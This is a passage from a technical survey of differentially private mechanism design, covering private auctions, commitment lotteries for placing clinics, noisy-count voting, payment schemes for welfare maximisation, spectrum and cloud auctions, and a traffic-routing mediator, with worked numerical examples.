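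With about 1/a² past rounds to learn from, the expected revenue falls short by at most (a + a²/ε) · kh, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here k is the number of bidders, h is the highest possible value and ε is the privacy parameter for each set of estimates. With 10,000 rounds, a is 0.01. At ε = 0.1, a + a²/ε is 0.011, so the noise adds a tenth to the sampling error. At ε = 0.01 it is 0.02, so the noise doubles the bound. However, the privacy parameter of the finished auction is 2kε, so the protection weakens as the number of bidders grows.

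The same work adapts the method to returning bidders. The seller first collects bids under an auction that penalises lying, then fits the private auction to those bids and uses it for all remaining rounds. This extends the guarantees to auctions tailored to bidders with different value distributions, which Huang and colleagues had left open. The method still requires either a large market or bidders who discount the future.

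Experiments are much rarer than theorems in this area. In *Towards Prior-Free Approximately Truthful One-Shot Auction Learning via Differential Privacy*, Reusche and Della Penna (2021) report a preliminary experiment with five bidders and three items, where each bidder values each item at 0 or 1. They train a neural network on only the bids at hand to act as the auction, and add noise during training. To measure the incentive to lie, they retrain the network for every false report that one bidder could make.

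| Noise level | Lowest revenue | Largest gain from lying |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99 | 0.34 |
| 0.03 | 1.86 | 0.35 |
| 0.05 | 1.71 | 0.15 |
| 0.09 | 1.19 | 0.20 |

A moderate amount of noise more than halved the gain from lying and reduced the lowest revenue by 14%. More noise reduced it by a further 26 percentage points and slightly increased the incentive to lie. The theorem on approximate truthfulness doesn't cover this auction, because Reusche and Della Penna add noise only to the part of the training signal that penalises gains from lying, while the part that raises revenue uses the unaltered bids. With only five bidders, noise large enough to hide one bidder's report also hides much of the demand.

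## Placing a public facility, with a penalty for lying

Under differential privacy, any report serves an agent nearly as well as the truth, so agents have little reason to be honest. Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010) raised this objection to McSherry and Talwar's approach in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, and showed that in some games a particular lie is the best choice whatever the other agents do. The objection applies only partly to the digital goods auction, because the sale held buyers to their reports, but many public decisions have no such built-in penalty for lying.

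### A game in which every buyer should lie

Nissim and colleagues' example is a small variation on that auction. The seller may charge only 0.5 or 1, and each buyer values a copy at slightly more than one of those prices. The seller draws the price as before, but any buyer may then buy at that price, whatever they reported.

A buyer who reports 0.5 removes one apparent sale at the price of 1 and none at the price of 0.5. This always makes the lower price, which every buyer prefers, more likely. Reporting 0.5 is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that no other report does better, whatever the other buyers report.

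Suppose 100 buyers all value a copy at 1.1 and ε is 0.1. If they are honest, the seller charges 1 with probability 0.92 and earns 0.96 per buyer on average. One buyer who reports 0.5 raises the chance that the seller charges 0.5 from 0.076 to 0.079, and gains about 0.002. If all 100 do the same, the seller charges 0.5 with probability 0.92 and average revenue falls to 0.54 per buyer. The theorem's limit on what a buyer can gain by lying alone still holds, but the seller loses almost half the revenue.

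A gain of 0.002 may be too small to make anyone lie. The profitable lie is always the same, so finding it takes no effort, but Leung and Lui (2012) point out in *Bayesian Mechanism Design with Efficiency, Privacy, and Approximate Truthfulness* that lying can also be uncomfortable.

Xiao (2012), in *Is Privacy Compatible with Truthfulness?*, finds the pricing example somewhat artificial, because no exactly truthful procedure comes close to the best revenue in that game even without privacy. He instead offers the case of a town that wants to place one facility on a line from 0 to 1 to minimise the residents' total distance to it. Building at the median reported position is optimal and exactly truthful, but the exponential mechanism gives residents a reason to lie.

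Xiao's example has two residents, at 0 and 2/3. If both are honest, the total distance is the same for every site between them and larger beyond 2/3, so sites between them are more likely to be drawn. If the resident at 2/3 claims to live at 1, every site on the line has the same total and the draw becomes uniform. The facility then lands more often between 2/3 and 1, close to the liar's real home. At ε = 1, the liar's expected distance falls from 0.281 to 0.278. The gain is small, but Xiao proves that the liar benefits at every ε, so the randomness creates an incentive to lie that the median rule didn't have.

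### Two clinics on a road

Nissim and colleagues' remedy relies on reactions, their term for what people do after the decision. For example, buyers decide whether to buy, and parents choose among the schools a town has built. A designer who can restrict these reactions can make liars worse off.

Suppose a county plans to build two clinics along a road with villages at kilometres 0, 1, 3 and 8. One household lives at km 0, one at km 1, three at km 3 and one at km 8. Each household reports its village and will later use the nearest clinic. The clinics must stand in two different villages, and the county wants the smallest total distance. The household at km 1 considers claiming to live at km 0:

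| Clinics at | Total distance if all are honest | Apparent total after the lie | Liar's real distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 13 km | 13 km | 0 km |
| 0 and 3 | 6 km | 5 km | 1 km |
| 0 and 8 | 10 km | 9 km | 1 km |
| 1 and 3 | 6 km | 7 km | 0 km |
| 1 and 8 | 7 km | 8 km | 0 km |
| 3 and 8 | 5 km | 6 km | 2 km |

If the county picks the sites with the lowest total, it puts the clinics at km 3 and km 8 when everyone reports honestly. The lie moves the clinic at km 8 to km 0, which shortens the liar's trip from 2 km to 1 km.

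Nissim and colleagues use a lottery to choose between two procedures, and agents must report before they know which one will run. Most of the time, the county uses the exponential mechanism and households go to whichever clinic they like. Nissim and colleagues limit the gain from any lie under this procedure to 2ε times the range of the utilities. If the range is the full 8 km of road, the limit is 16ε km, or 16 metres at ε = 0.001.

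With a small probability λ, the county instead uses what Nissim and colleagues call a commitment mechanism, which ignores the goal of short trips. In this example, it picks one of the neighbouring pairs (0 and 1, 1 and 3, or 3 and 8) with equal probability and builds there. Each household must then use the clinic nearest to the village it reported. Honest households lose nothing, because they would have chosen that clinic anyway. But if the clinics are at km 0 and km 1, the household that falsely claimed km 0 has to travel 1 km even though its own village has a clinic. With either of the other two pairs, the lie makes no difference. The expected loss from this lie when the mechanism is used is 1/3 km, and no false report from any village has a smaller expected loss.

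Over the whole lottery, a lie costs at least λ/3 km on average and gains less than 16ε km. Honesty is therefore strictly best if λ is at least 48ε. At ε = 0.001, the county needs to run the commitment mechanism only 4.8% of the time. The general condition is

λ · p · g ≥ 2ε.

Here p is the smallest probability that the commitment mechanism gives to any of its outcomes. For every possible lie, at least one of those outcomes makes the liar lose at least g, measured as a share of the utility range. In the example, p is 1/3 and g is 1/8.

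The penalty would be far too weak without the exponential mechanism. If the county normally chose the pair with the lowest total, the lie would gain a full 1 km, and the county would have to run the commitment mechanism three times out of four to deter it. Nissim and colleagues also describe a pricing game in which enforcing reports every time still fails to deter lying. Each of n buyers values a copy at either 1/n or a little over 1, and the seller charges 1 if anyone reports the high value and 1/n otherwise. When everyone reports 1/n, a buyer with the high value gets a copy almost free, while an honest report would raise the price to 1 and remove nearly all of that gain. All buyers therefore keep understating their values, and the seller earns 1/n per buyer when it could have earned up to 1.

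### Setting the odds of the lottery

The county loses in two ways. First, the commitment mechanism may build in bad places, and the chance of this, λ = 2ε/(pg), is proportional to ε. Second, the exponential mechanism may miss the best pair. With n households, the resulting loss per household is proportional to 1/(nε), up to a logarithmic factor. The sum of the two losses is smallest when ε is proportional to 1/√n, which makes both losses proportional to 1/√n.

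With N possible outcomes and L = ln(npgN/2), Nissim and colleagues set ε = √(pgL/n). They prove that the average loss per agent is then at most

6 · √(L/(pgn)),

again as a share of the utility range. This also fills a gap that they had criticised in McSherry and Talwar's work, which gave no rule for balancing truthfulness against the quality of the outcome when choosing ε.

Six households are far too few for this lottery. The table shows what happens if the four villages grow in the same proportions. The best pair remains km 3 and km 8, with an average trip of 0.83 km.

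| Households | ε | Chance of the commitment mechanism | Extra distance per household | Limit guaranteed by the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 0.0068 | 33% | 0.28 km | 7.8 km |
| 60,000 | 0.0025 | 12% | 0.11 km | 2.9 km |
| 600,000 | 0.0009 | 4.2% | 0.022 km | 1.0 km |
| 6,000,000 | 0.0003 | 1.5% | 0.007 km | 0.35 km |

The theorem's limit is much higher than the actual loss, partly because the proof counts every run of the commitment mechanism as a total loss. In the larger counties, nearly all the extra distance comes from those runs.

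A well-designed commitment mechanism can make p much larger. Suppose the road has nine evenly spaced villages. If the county picks uniformly among all ways of placing two clinics, counting order and allowing both in one village, p is 1/81. If it picks uniformly among the eight pairs of neighbouring villages, p is 1/8. With four clinics, the uniform choice over all placements gives 1/6,561, but the county can still achieve 1/8 by picking a neighbouring pair in the same way and putting one clinic in the first village and three in the second.

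The penalty works less well if people can live anywhere along the road. Someone who misstates their address by five metres risks only a few metres of extra travel, so the commitment mechanism can't deter very small lies. Nissim and colleagues show how to make all larger lies unprofitable by varying the spacing between the randomly placed facilities. The loss then shrinks like 1/n^(1/3), up to a logarithmic factor. For two clinics, their bound on the loss is at least the length of the road until there are more than 1.5 billion households.

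### Where the penalty can work

The method requires a finite list of possible reports, or extra structure such as distances on a line. The number of possible outcomes must not grow too quickly with the number of agents. Nissim and colleagues give matching people into pairs as a case where it grows too quickly. No single agent may have much effect on the quality of any given outcome. This rules out maximising revenue from the sale of one item, because if every bidder values the item at 0 and one changes to 1, the highest possible revenue jumps from 0 to 1.

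The designer must also be able to restrict what agents do afterwards, and the restriction must leave liars worse off. If the road had only one clinic, every household would use it whatever it had reported, so the commitment mechanism would penalize nobody. With two clinics, each must turn away patients assigned to the other. Nissim and colleagues consider such powers common, since taxes and auction payments also bind people after the outcome is known.

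In the clinic example, honesty is best whatever the other households do, because each household knows its own address and can tell which clinic suits it. The guarantee is weaker when agents need each other's information. Nissim and colleagues mention flats in one building that share a fire risk, where each owner knows only part of what determines the value of insurance. Honesty is then best only if the other owners are honest too, so a malicious neighbour could mean that honesty is no longer an owner's best choice.

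A malicious agent may also accept a longer trip in order to do harm, so the penalty may not deter it. But a saboteur can't do much damage here, even without randomness. A false report changes the apparent total for any pair of clinics by at most 7 km. If the county picks the pair with the lowest apparent total, one saboteur can therefore add at most 7 km to the combined distance of all the other households. In the county of 600,000 households, the lottery adds about 13,500 km each time everyone visits a clinic, as much as 1,900 saboteurs could add, so a county that feared only sabotage would do better without it.

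### What the lottery gives up

The commitment mechanism deters lying only if it actually builds clinics in randomly chosen places. Leung and Lui argue that a good average result isn't enough for decisions such as presidential elections or kidney allocation, where it may be unethical to choose anything but the best outcome.

Leung and Lui propose using a rule without added randomness and relying on each agent's uncertainty about the others. If the other agents' information is random and enough of them report it honestly, one report rarely decides the outcome. They prove approximate truthfulness for several such rules, even when a limited number of agents deviate arbitrarily and a small coalition coordinates its lies. Unlike differential privacy, the guarantee depends on assumptions about how the agents' information is distributed.

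The paper makes honesty exactly optimal by letting the designer check a small number of reports. This suits facts that can be verified, such as the paper's example of addresses, so a county could check reported addresses instead of placing clinics at random.

Nissim and colleagues' lottery also lacks ordinary differential privacy. The choice of sites remains differentially private, but the commitment mechanism also assigns each household a clinic based directly on its report. The lottery is still jointly differentially private in the clinic example, because one household's report hardly affects the sites or the other households' assignments. Joint differential privacy is enough to preserve the incentive to report truthfully, but anyone who sees a household's assignment learns something about its report.

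### Adding imaginary residents

Xiao's solution keeps both privacy and exact truthfulness. It starts from a procedure that is already exactly truthful and changes only its input. To place a single clinic in one of the four villages, the county would proceed as follows:

1. Count the households that report each village.
2. Draw a random whole number for each village, positive or negative, from a distribution shaped like the Laplace distribution. If any draw exceeds a limit τ in size, replace all the draws with 0.
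3. Add the draw plus τ to each village's count, so that no count can fall below the true number of reports.
4. Build the clinic at the median of the adjusted counts.

The adjusted counts describe a population of real and imaginary households. The median rule is exactly truthful for every population, and no household can affect how many imaginary households are added, so a lie never helps. Xiao's proof needs the shift by τ because, if the county instead replaced negative counts with 0, the number of imaginary households could depend on the reports.

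The procedure satisfies the looser (ε, δ) form of differential privacy, because the draws occasionally exceed τ. With ε = 0.2 and δ = one in a million, τ is about 153. Xiao's proof then limits the total loss to 16τ, or about 2,450, times the length of the road. For 600,000 households on the 8 km road, the loss averages at most 33 metres per household. The limit on the total loss grows with the number of possible reports but not with the population. For one facility anywhere on a line, Xiao first rounds locations to a grid, and the loss per resident then shrinks like 1/√n, up to a logarithmic factor.

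This method needs a good exactly truthful procedure to start from, so it doesn't replace the lottery for two clinics. The best such procedure that Nissim and colleagues cite for two facilities guarantees only that the total distance is within four times the optimum, and adding imaginary residents wouldn't improve that. But if the designer can use payments, exactly truthful procedures exist for maximising total utility in general, and Xiao's method works with all of them as long as the list of possible reports is short.

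### Agents who value their privacy

So far, agents have cared only about the outcome. Some people also dislike revealing information about themselves, and this can bring back the incentive to lie. A household that would report km 0 wherever it lived reveals nothing about its address. Under differential privacy, it also gives up very little influence over the outcome, so even a mild dislike of revealing its address may outweigh the benefit of honesty.

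Xiao shows that this can happen even with his own procedure. Suppose the county publishes the adjusted counts as well as the clinic's location. If all the other households live in one village, the chance that one report moves the clinic shrinks exponentially as the population grows, but the published counts still reveal about as much about each household. So in a large enough county, a household that places any realistic value on privacy is better off hiding its address.

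Chen, Chong and colleagues (2012), in *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy*, restore honesty by publishing only the outcome and modelling the harm from exposure differently. They assume that an outcome reveals little about an agent if it would have been almost equally likely whatever that agent had reported. The harm then depends on the outcome and the procedure but not on the agent's own report, because an observer draws the same conclusions from the same outcome.

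They apply this to a two-candidate election with a noisy vote count, like the one described by Nissim and Xiao. With the noise and the other votes fixed, a voter who prefers candidate A either can or can't change the winner. If the voter can't, voting for B changes neither the outcome nor the voter's exposure. If the voter can, voting for B makes B win, and the voter loses the full value of having A in office. Voting honestly is therefore best if that value is at least twice the largest privacy cost of any outcome. The argument works even in a lopsided election, because the expected privacy cost of a vote shrinks along with its chance of changing the result.

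Pai and Roth describe a simple model in which the privacy cost is ε times a personal constant. If that constant is 500 dollars and the voter values A's victory at 100 dollars, any ε up to 0.1 is small enough. Chen and colleagues prove that the number of voters who get their preferred candidate is then, on average, less than 1/ε below the maximum. With ε = 0.1, the average shortfall is less than ten voters, regardless of the size of the electorate.

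The same reasoning applies to a single clinic placed at the median of noisy counts. Any lie that moves the clinic moves it at least one village farther from the liar, so honesty is best if each household cares enough about the shortest distance between villages. Chen and colleagues use a slightly different noise distribution from Xiao's, which gives the stricter form of differential privacy, without δ.

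This approach requires people to care about the outcome. A voter with no preference between the candidates who dislikes exposure may gain by misreporting at any ε above zero. Chen and colleagues compare their work with a model by Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky that rewards honesty separately from the public result. In a poll on which of two magazines is more popular, for example, each participant receives a copy of the magazine they voted for. This gives people a reason to answer honestly even if they don't care which magazine wins, but the organiser must be able to hand out such rewards without revealing who received what.

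## Spectrum and cloud auctions with payments

The lottery over clinic sites and Xiao's imaginary residents both restore exact truthfulness without money, but each works only for certain problems. A designer who can charge the agents has a more general method. In *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare*, Huang and Kannan (2012) add payments to the exponential mechanism so that honesty is exactly optimal. The method covers any decision meant to maximise welfare, the sum of the agents' values. The payments don't improve the outcome, however, and any differentially private procedure must sometimes miss the best one.

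### What the exponential mechanism maximises

Let agent i value outcome r at vᵢ(r) and report bᵢ(r), both between 0 and 1. One agent can change an outcome's total reported value by at most 1, so the exponential mechanism draws outcome r with probability proportional to exp((ε/2) · Σᵢ bᵢ(r)).

The standard deterministic way to get agents to report honestly is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule. It picks the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each agent the amount by which its report lowered the total for everyone else. An agent's gain then equals everyone's total value minus a sum it can't influence. An honest report makes the rule maximise the true total, so it also maximises the agent's gain.

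The exponential mechanism doesn't always pick the highest total, so the VCG payments don't suit it. But Huang and Kannan show that its lottery does maximise a related quantity,

E(total value) + (2/ε) · S.

Here S is the entropy of the lottery, which measures how evenly the lottery spreads probability across outcomes. Entropy is 0 if one outcome is certain and ln N if all N outcomes are equally likely. Physicists use the same fact about gases, where the Gibbs distribution minimises free energy and temperature corresponds to 1/ε.

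The payments follow the VCG pattern with this new quantity in place of the total. Agent i pays

pᵢ = (2/ε) · ln Σᵣ exp((ε/2) · Σₖ≠ᵢ bₖ(r)) − E(Σₖ≠ᵢ bₖ(r)) − (2/ε) · S.

The first term is the highest value of the quantity that the others could reach if agent i's report were ignored. The remaining terms subtract what they reach under the lottery used. Agent i's expected gain is its true value minus this payment, which equals the quantity computed with i's true values, minus a term that i can't affect. If i reports honestly, the mechanism maximises the quantity computed with those true values, so no other report can do better. As ε grows, the entropy term shrinks and the mechanism approaches VCG.

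### A lift or solar panels

Twenty residents of a block of flats must choose between a lift and solar panels. No resident values either at more than 1,000 dollars, which serves as the unit. Nineteen of them report values that add up to 10,000 dollars for the lift and 10,300 for the panels. The last resident values the lift at 800 dollars and the panels at nothing. With ε = 1, the possible reports for the lift compare as follows:

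| Reported value of the lift | Chance of the lift | Payment | Expected gain after payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.3% | 0 | 370.1 |
| 600 | 53.7% | 22.5 | 407.5 |
| 800 (honest) | 56.2% | 39.8 | 410.0 |
| 1,000 | 58.7% | 61.8 | 407.5 |

Reporting 1,000 would gain the resident about 20 dollars if there were no payments, but with payments it adds 22 dollars to the resident's bill, for a net loss of a little over 2 dollars. Under VCG, the block would certainly install the lift and the resident would pay 300 dollars. At ε = 20, the lottery is already close to that, with a 99.3% chance of the lift and a payment of 299 dollars.

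The resident pays the 39.8 dollars whichever option the lottery picks, and so loses money if it picks the panels. Honest agents gain on average but not in every case. Huang and Kannan explain why no useful private scheme can guarantee that honest agents never lose. Under that guarantee, an agent who values nothing could never be charged. If an agent with a positive value could be charged, the probability of a charge would rise from zero by an infinite factor, and differential privacy allows only a bounded one.

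Payments can also reveal reports. To prevent this, Huang and Kannan add Laplace noise with scale 1/ε if each agent sees only its own payment, and n/ε if everyone sees all n payments. The noise has mean zero, so honesty remains optimal for agents who care only about their average payoff. In the block of flats, however, the noise would have a scale of 1,000 dollars on a 40-dollar bill, or 20,000 dollars if the bills were public. Designers who only want honest reports can leave this noise out.

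### What the randomness adds to VCG

VCG is already exactly truthful, so apart from privacy, the main reason to add randomness is to guard against collusion. In a variant of the example, two residents each value the lift at 200 dollars, while the other eighteen value it at 10,000 in total and the panels at 10,600. Under VCG, honest reports lead to the panels. If the pair both claim 1,000 dollars, the block installs the lift. Each gains 200 dollars and pays nothing, because the other's false report would be enough to get the lift installed.

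In the lottery with ε = 1, the same joint lie leaves each of them $17 worse off than reporting honestly would. Their best joint lie, reporting about $400 each, gains each of them only about $2.50.

The randomness can let a malicious agent do more harm. Suppose nineteen residents value the lift at 10,000 dollars in total and the panels at 6,000, and the twentieth wants only to harm them. Under VCG, a false report of 1,000 dollars for the panels changes nothing. In the lottery, it raises the chance of the panels from 11.9% to 18.2% and reduces the others' expected value by 253 dollars, while the malicious resident pays only 33. The payment is small because the false report makes the lottery more random, and the entropy term in the payment formula therefore offsets most of the charge for the harm.

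### Why some loss remains

Payments change what agents report, but the lottery still sometimes picks an inferior outcome. In the first example, the block misses the lift 44% of the time, at an average cost of 219 dollars. In general, the expected loss is at most (2/ε) · ln N. The mechanism's lottery maximizes expected welfare plus an entropy term, so its total is at least that of a lottery that always picks the best outcome, which has zero entropy. The entropy term is at most (2/ε) · ln N, so expected welfare can't fall below the best by more than that.

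No private procedure can avoid a loss of this kind. Suppose there are 1,000 possible outcomes and ε = 0.1. Sixty-two agents value outcome 1 at 1 and the rest at 0, and everyone else is indifferent. The probabilities of the 1,000 outcomes add up to 1, so at least one outcome, say outcome 700, has a probability of at most 0.001. If all 62 agents want outcome 700 instead, their changed reports can raise its probability by a factor of at most e^(62ε), as with colluding agents, so its new probability is at most e^6.2/1,000, or 0.49. The procedure therefore fails to choose the only valuable outcome more than half the time and loses at least 31 units of welfare on average.

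When agents may assign any values to the N outcomes, the same reasoning shows that a loss of at least about ln(N/2)/(2ε) is unavoidable. The exponential mechanism's upper bound on loss is (2/ε) · ln N, which is only about four times larger when N is large. The argument doesn't depend on incentives, so it also applies when nobody tries to manipulate the procedure.

How much this matters depends on the number of outcomes relative to the number of agents. Huang and Kannan's most favourable case is a government choosing a few public projects. Choosing three hospital sites from 50 candidates gives 19,600 possible combinations, and at ε = 0.1 the average loss is at most 198 units, which is negligible in a city of a million people. Huang and Kannan cite earlier work showing that the exponential mechanism makes the best possible trade-off here.

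Matching is much harder. If 100 oil companies are to receive one oil field each, there are 100! possible assignments, and at ε = 0.1 the limit on the loss is about 7,300 units, far more than the fields' maximum total value of 100. Huang and Kannan prove that no differentially private procedure can guarantee welfare close to the best when ε is this small. In their example, each of n companies wants a single field, chosen at random. About 63% of the fields are then wanted by someone, so a procedure whose expected welfare is within n/10 of the best must give companies their wanted field at least half the time on average. But each field can go to only one company, so a company's average chance of getting a field it doesn't want is at most 1/(2(n − 1)). A company must therefore be able to change its chance of getting some field by a factor of n − 1 by changing which field it reports wanting. Differential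 privacy allows that only if e^ε ≥ n − 1, which for 100 companies means an ε of at least 4.6.

This proof compares what one company receives under two different reports it could submit. Joint differential privacy lets what a company receives depend on its own report without limit, so the lower bound does not extend to procedures that hide a company's report only from the other companies.

Huang and Kannan prove a similar result for a government that buys road links to connect k cities as cheaply as possible. Any private procedure whose expected cost is within k/24 of the minimum needs an ε that grows with log k. In both settings, their mechanism's loss is of the best possible order. They can run the road auction exactly in reasonable time, but for matching, drawing from the exact lottery appears too slow. They approximate it instead, so honesty is optimal only up to a very small error.

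### Leasing radio channels

Most applied work concerns radio spectrum. Licence holders often leave channels idle in some places and could lease them to other users. Users who are far enough apart can share a channel, so one channel may have many buyers, but finding the best allocation is computationally hard.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Differentially Private Spectrum Auction With Approximate Revenue Maximization*, adapt the single-price auction for digital goods to this setting. Their design, DEAR, works as follows:

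1. The auctioneer divides the map into hexagons so small that any two bidders in the same hexagon interfere with each other. Seven colours mark the hexagons so that bidders in different hexagons of one colour never interfere.
2. For each price on a list, the auctioneer drops everyone who bid less. In each hexagon, the auctioneer then picks as many of the remaining bidders at random as there are channels, or all of them if there are fewer.
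3. The auctioneer finds the colour with the most picks. The price times that number is the revenue at this price.
4. The auctioneer draws a price with probability proportional to exp(ε × revenue) and sells to the corresponding picks at that price.

The exponent lacks the usual factor of ½, so the price is 2ε-differentially private. DEAR is approximately truthful, and a bidder provably gains at most 4ε times the highest possible value by lying. At ε = 0.5, that limit is twice the most any bidder could gain.

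The revenue guarantee is also loose. If OPT is the highest revenue from a single price and the list has P prices, expected revenue is at least OPT/7 − (3/ε) · ln(e + ε · OPT · P). The bound divides OPT by seven because only one colour wins. With 100 prices and ε = 0.1, the bound is positive only when OPT exceeds about 2,100.

Zhu, Li and colleagues simulate auctions with far smaller sums, with revenues below 65. They place 100 to 1,500 bidders at random in a square with sides of 5 km, draw bids uniformly between 0 and 1, and average the results over 1,000 runs. They compare DEAR with two exactly truthful auctions that do not protect privacy. With 20 or 30 channels, DEAR earned more at both ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.5. With 15 channels, it fell slightly behind with more than 1,000 bidders at ε = 0.1, or more than 1,200 at ε = 0.5.

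The two rival auctions set a winner's price from the bid of a nearby competitor who lost, so they earn little where bidders are sparse. DEAR's lead over them therefore doesn't show how much revenue its randomness loses. A comparison with DEAR's own best price would have shown this, but the simulations don't include one. They do measure how much changing one bid alters the price probabilities. The largest change in the logarithm of any probability stayed below 0.018 at ε = 0.1 and below 0.085 at ε = 0.5, less than a tenth of the theorem's limits of 0.2 and 1.

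### Auctions with many sellers

Chen, Ni and colleagues (2018), in *Differentially Private Double Spectrum Auction with Approximate Social Welfare Maximization*, let many sellers and many buyers trade at once. Welfare here is the winning buyers' total value minus the winning sellers'. Their auction, DDSM, has three steps:

1. The auctioneer sorts buyers into groups whose members don't interfere, without looking at their bids. A group's bid is its lowest member's bid times its size.
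2. For each pair of a selling price and a higher or equal group price, the auctioneer works out which sellers and groups would trade. If one side has too many candidates, a random draw decides among them.
3. The exponential mechanism draws the selling price and then the group price, scoring each by the welfare it would produce. Members of a winning group split the group price equally.

The auctioneer can improve the result by drawing both prices together, which avoids splitting ε between two draws. It can also improve it by scoring each pair of prices on the number of trades instead of welfare. With bids of up to 50, one report in a group of ten buyers could change welfare by up to 499, but Chen, Ni and colleagues put the sensitivity of the number of trades at 1. The number of trades only approximates welfare, since many trades may each be worth little, but scoring on it raised welfare in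 their simulations.

The simulations place buyers in a 2 km by 2 km square, where buyers within 500 metres of each other interfere. Bids range from 1 to 50 and asks from 1 to 100, and each result is an average of 100 runs. With 800 sellers, 200 buyers and a total ε of 1, the basic auction achieved nearly 90% of the best possible welfare when it split ε evenly between the draws. With 200 sellers and 800 buyers instead, the improved auction exceeded 90% once ε was above 0.5.

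TRUST, an older double auction without privacy, also stayed above 90% in these simulations and is exactly truthful. Under DDSM, which is only approximately truthful, a participant can gain at most ε times the largest possible profit by lying, so at ε = 0.5 a seller might gain up to 49.5 when no price exceeds 100. A designer who cares only about honesty and welfare would do better with TRUST.

*Designing differentially private spectrum auction mechanisms* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2015) proposes DIARY, another single-seller auction, which aims for high revenue and adds a method for treating bidders fairly. The survey *Differential Privacy in Cognitive Radio Networks* (2021) reports that DIARY earned more than the auctions it was compared with. Chen, Ni and colleagues list DIARY as approximately truthful, but they also put Zhu and Shin's auction, which is exactly truthful, in that group.

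### Exactly truthful spectrum and cloud auctions

Zhu and Shin (2015), in *Differentially Private and Strategy-Proof Spectrum Auction with Approximate Revenue Maximization*, apply Huang and Kannan's payments to revenue maximisation. They assume the seller knows how each bidder's values are distributed. The seller converts each bid into a virtual bid by subtracting an allowance for what the seller must leave to the bidder. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, a bid of b becomes 2b − 1. In any truthful auction, expected revenue equals the winners' expected total virtual value, so a method for maximising welfare can maximise revenue when applied to virtual bids.

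This auction is exactly truthful and close to optimal, but the seller would have to consider every possible allocation of the channel. Zhu and Shin therefore offer a faster version, PASS. It draws winners one at a time, favouring those with high virtual bids and few potential conflicts, and after each draw removes everyone who would interfere with the winner. A higher bid never reduces a bidder's chance of winning. That is enough for exact truthfulness if a bidder who bids b pays

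b · y(b) − ∫₀ᵇ y(z) dz,

where y(z) is the chance of winning with a bid of z. If that chance were simply z, for example, the payment would be b²/2. A bidder with value v would then expect to gain vb − b²/2, which is largest at b = v.

PASS keeps exact truthfulness but gives up some revenue. With high probability, it earns at least a twelfth of the optimum, minus a term that grows with ln n. In simulations at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, it earned more than DEAR in nearly all cases with five channels. With ten channels, DEAR earned more when there were fewer than 1,000 bidders. PASS has an advantage because it is given the distribution of values, which DEAR does not need. Its privacy guarantee in these tests was weak because Zhu and Shin set δ to 0.25, which lets the probability of an event exceed the limit set by ε alone by up to 0.25. This does not affect its truthfulness, which comes from the payments.

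Cloud providers face a similar problem when they sell computing capacity. Chen, Ni and colleagues call PADS, a 2017 design by Xu and colleagues, the first differentially private design for allocating this capacity. The survey *More Than Privacy* describes a private auction for cloud resources as strategy-proof, meaning exactly truthful. *Differentially Private Combinatorial Cloud Auction* (2020) extends private cloud auctions to buyers who bid for bundles of resources, and tests its design, DPCA, in simulations.

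## Routing drivers through a mediator

A navigation service can collect destinations and suggest routes, but unlike an auctioneer, who decides who gets a channel and what they pay, it cannot impose an outcome. Drivers can lie about where they are going, ignore the advice or switch the app off. Rogers and Roth (2013), in *Asymptotically Truthful Equilibrium Selection in Large Congestion Games*, design a mediator for this situation and prove that a driver has little to gain by misleading it if there are enough drivers. Kearns and colleagues later included the method in a general theory of mediators.

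The journalist Rogers (2014) reported that some Los Angeles residents planned to send phony crash reports to the navigation app Waze to keep drivers off their streets, but months later the cars were still there. Schneier on Security's *Waze Data Poisoning* (2016) quotes the company's explanation that the next ten drivers to pass a fake accident will report that it isn't there. Rogers and Roth try to deter drivers from lying about their destinations, which other drivers can't correct in this way. Their model treats road conditions as known, so it doesn't cover fake crashes.

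### How a false destination clears a road

Suppose eleven drivers leave a suburb each morning. Ten are going to the city centre, either through a tunnel, or over a bridge and then along a ring road. The eleventh works at the far end of the bridge. The bridge and the ring road each take one minute per car, and the tunnel takes 2.5 minutes plus one minute per car. The service computes an equilibrium from the reported destinations and suggests to each driver their route in that equilibrium.

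If the eleventh driver is honest, the service sends four of the others over the bridge and six through the tunnel. With five cars on the bridge, the crossing takes five minutes. But the eleventh driver could claim to be going to a hospital reachable only by the bridge and the ring road. The service then predicts another car on the ring road and moves one of the others to the tunnel. The liar crosses the bridge in four minutes and stops at work as usual.

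With a thousand times as many drivers and proportionally wider roads, the same lie would move at most one car and save a tiny fraction of a second. But a large population doesn't always protect the mediator. In the earlier game of beaches and mountains, one false report sent all 100 people to a different place. People in that game prefer company, and passengers on some kinds of transport also benefit from it. Shared minibuses, for example, may run more often when more people use them.

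A suggested route, like a time slot for charging a car, has to suit the person who receives it. Rogers and Roth therefore use joint differential privacy, which limits how much drivers can affect each other's suggestions but not their own.

### Simulating traffic with noisy counts

The method covers congestion games, in which people choose among shared facilities and how well each facility serves its users depends only on how many people use it. Suppose a city has m roads and n drivers, and no route uses more than L roads. The delay on each road is between 0 and 1, so no trip's total delay exceeds L. To find a good route for one driver, the service needs the number of cars on each road but not the drivers' identities.

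Rogers and Roth's algorithm works as follows:

1. Each driver reports a start and a destination. The service assigns each driver a provisional route with as few roads as possible.
2. The service keeps a noisy running count of the cars on each road. It uses the same tree aggregation as the sellers in repeated auctions, so the noise grows only slowly with the number of updates.
3. The service goes through the drivers in turn. If the noisy counts suggest that a driver could save at least α, it moves that driver to the route that looks fastest and updates the counts.
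4. After 2mn/α rounds, the service stops and sends each driver their latest route. If any driver switches routes more than k times before then, it stops early and suggests nothing.

All of this happens inside the service's computer before anyone sets off.

The simulation settles because every switch lowers the same total. This total sums, over all roads, the delays that a road with y cars would have with one car, two cars and so on up to y. It is at most mn, and each switch lowers it by exactly the amount of delay the driver saves. Noise can make a switch look better than it is, but if α is more than four times the largest error in a route's estimated delay, every switch still saves the driver at least α/2, so there are at most 2mn/α switches.

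The noise must be large enough to hide every switch by any one driver, so Rogers and Roth also need to limit how often a driver can switch. A driver who has just switched has almost nothing to gain from another change. Each later switch by someone else adds at most 2Lσ to what this driver could save, where σ is the most that one extra car can change the delay on a road. Many other drivers must therefore switch before this driver does so again. This gives the limit used in the stopping rule,

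k = 8Lmnσ/α².

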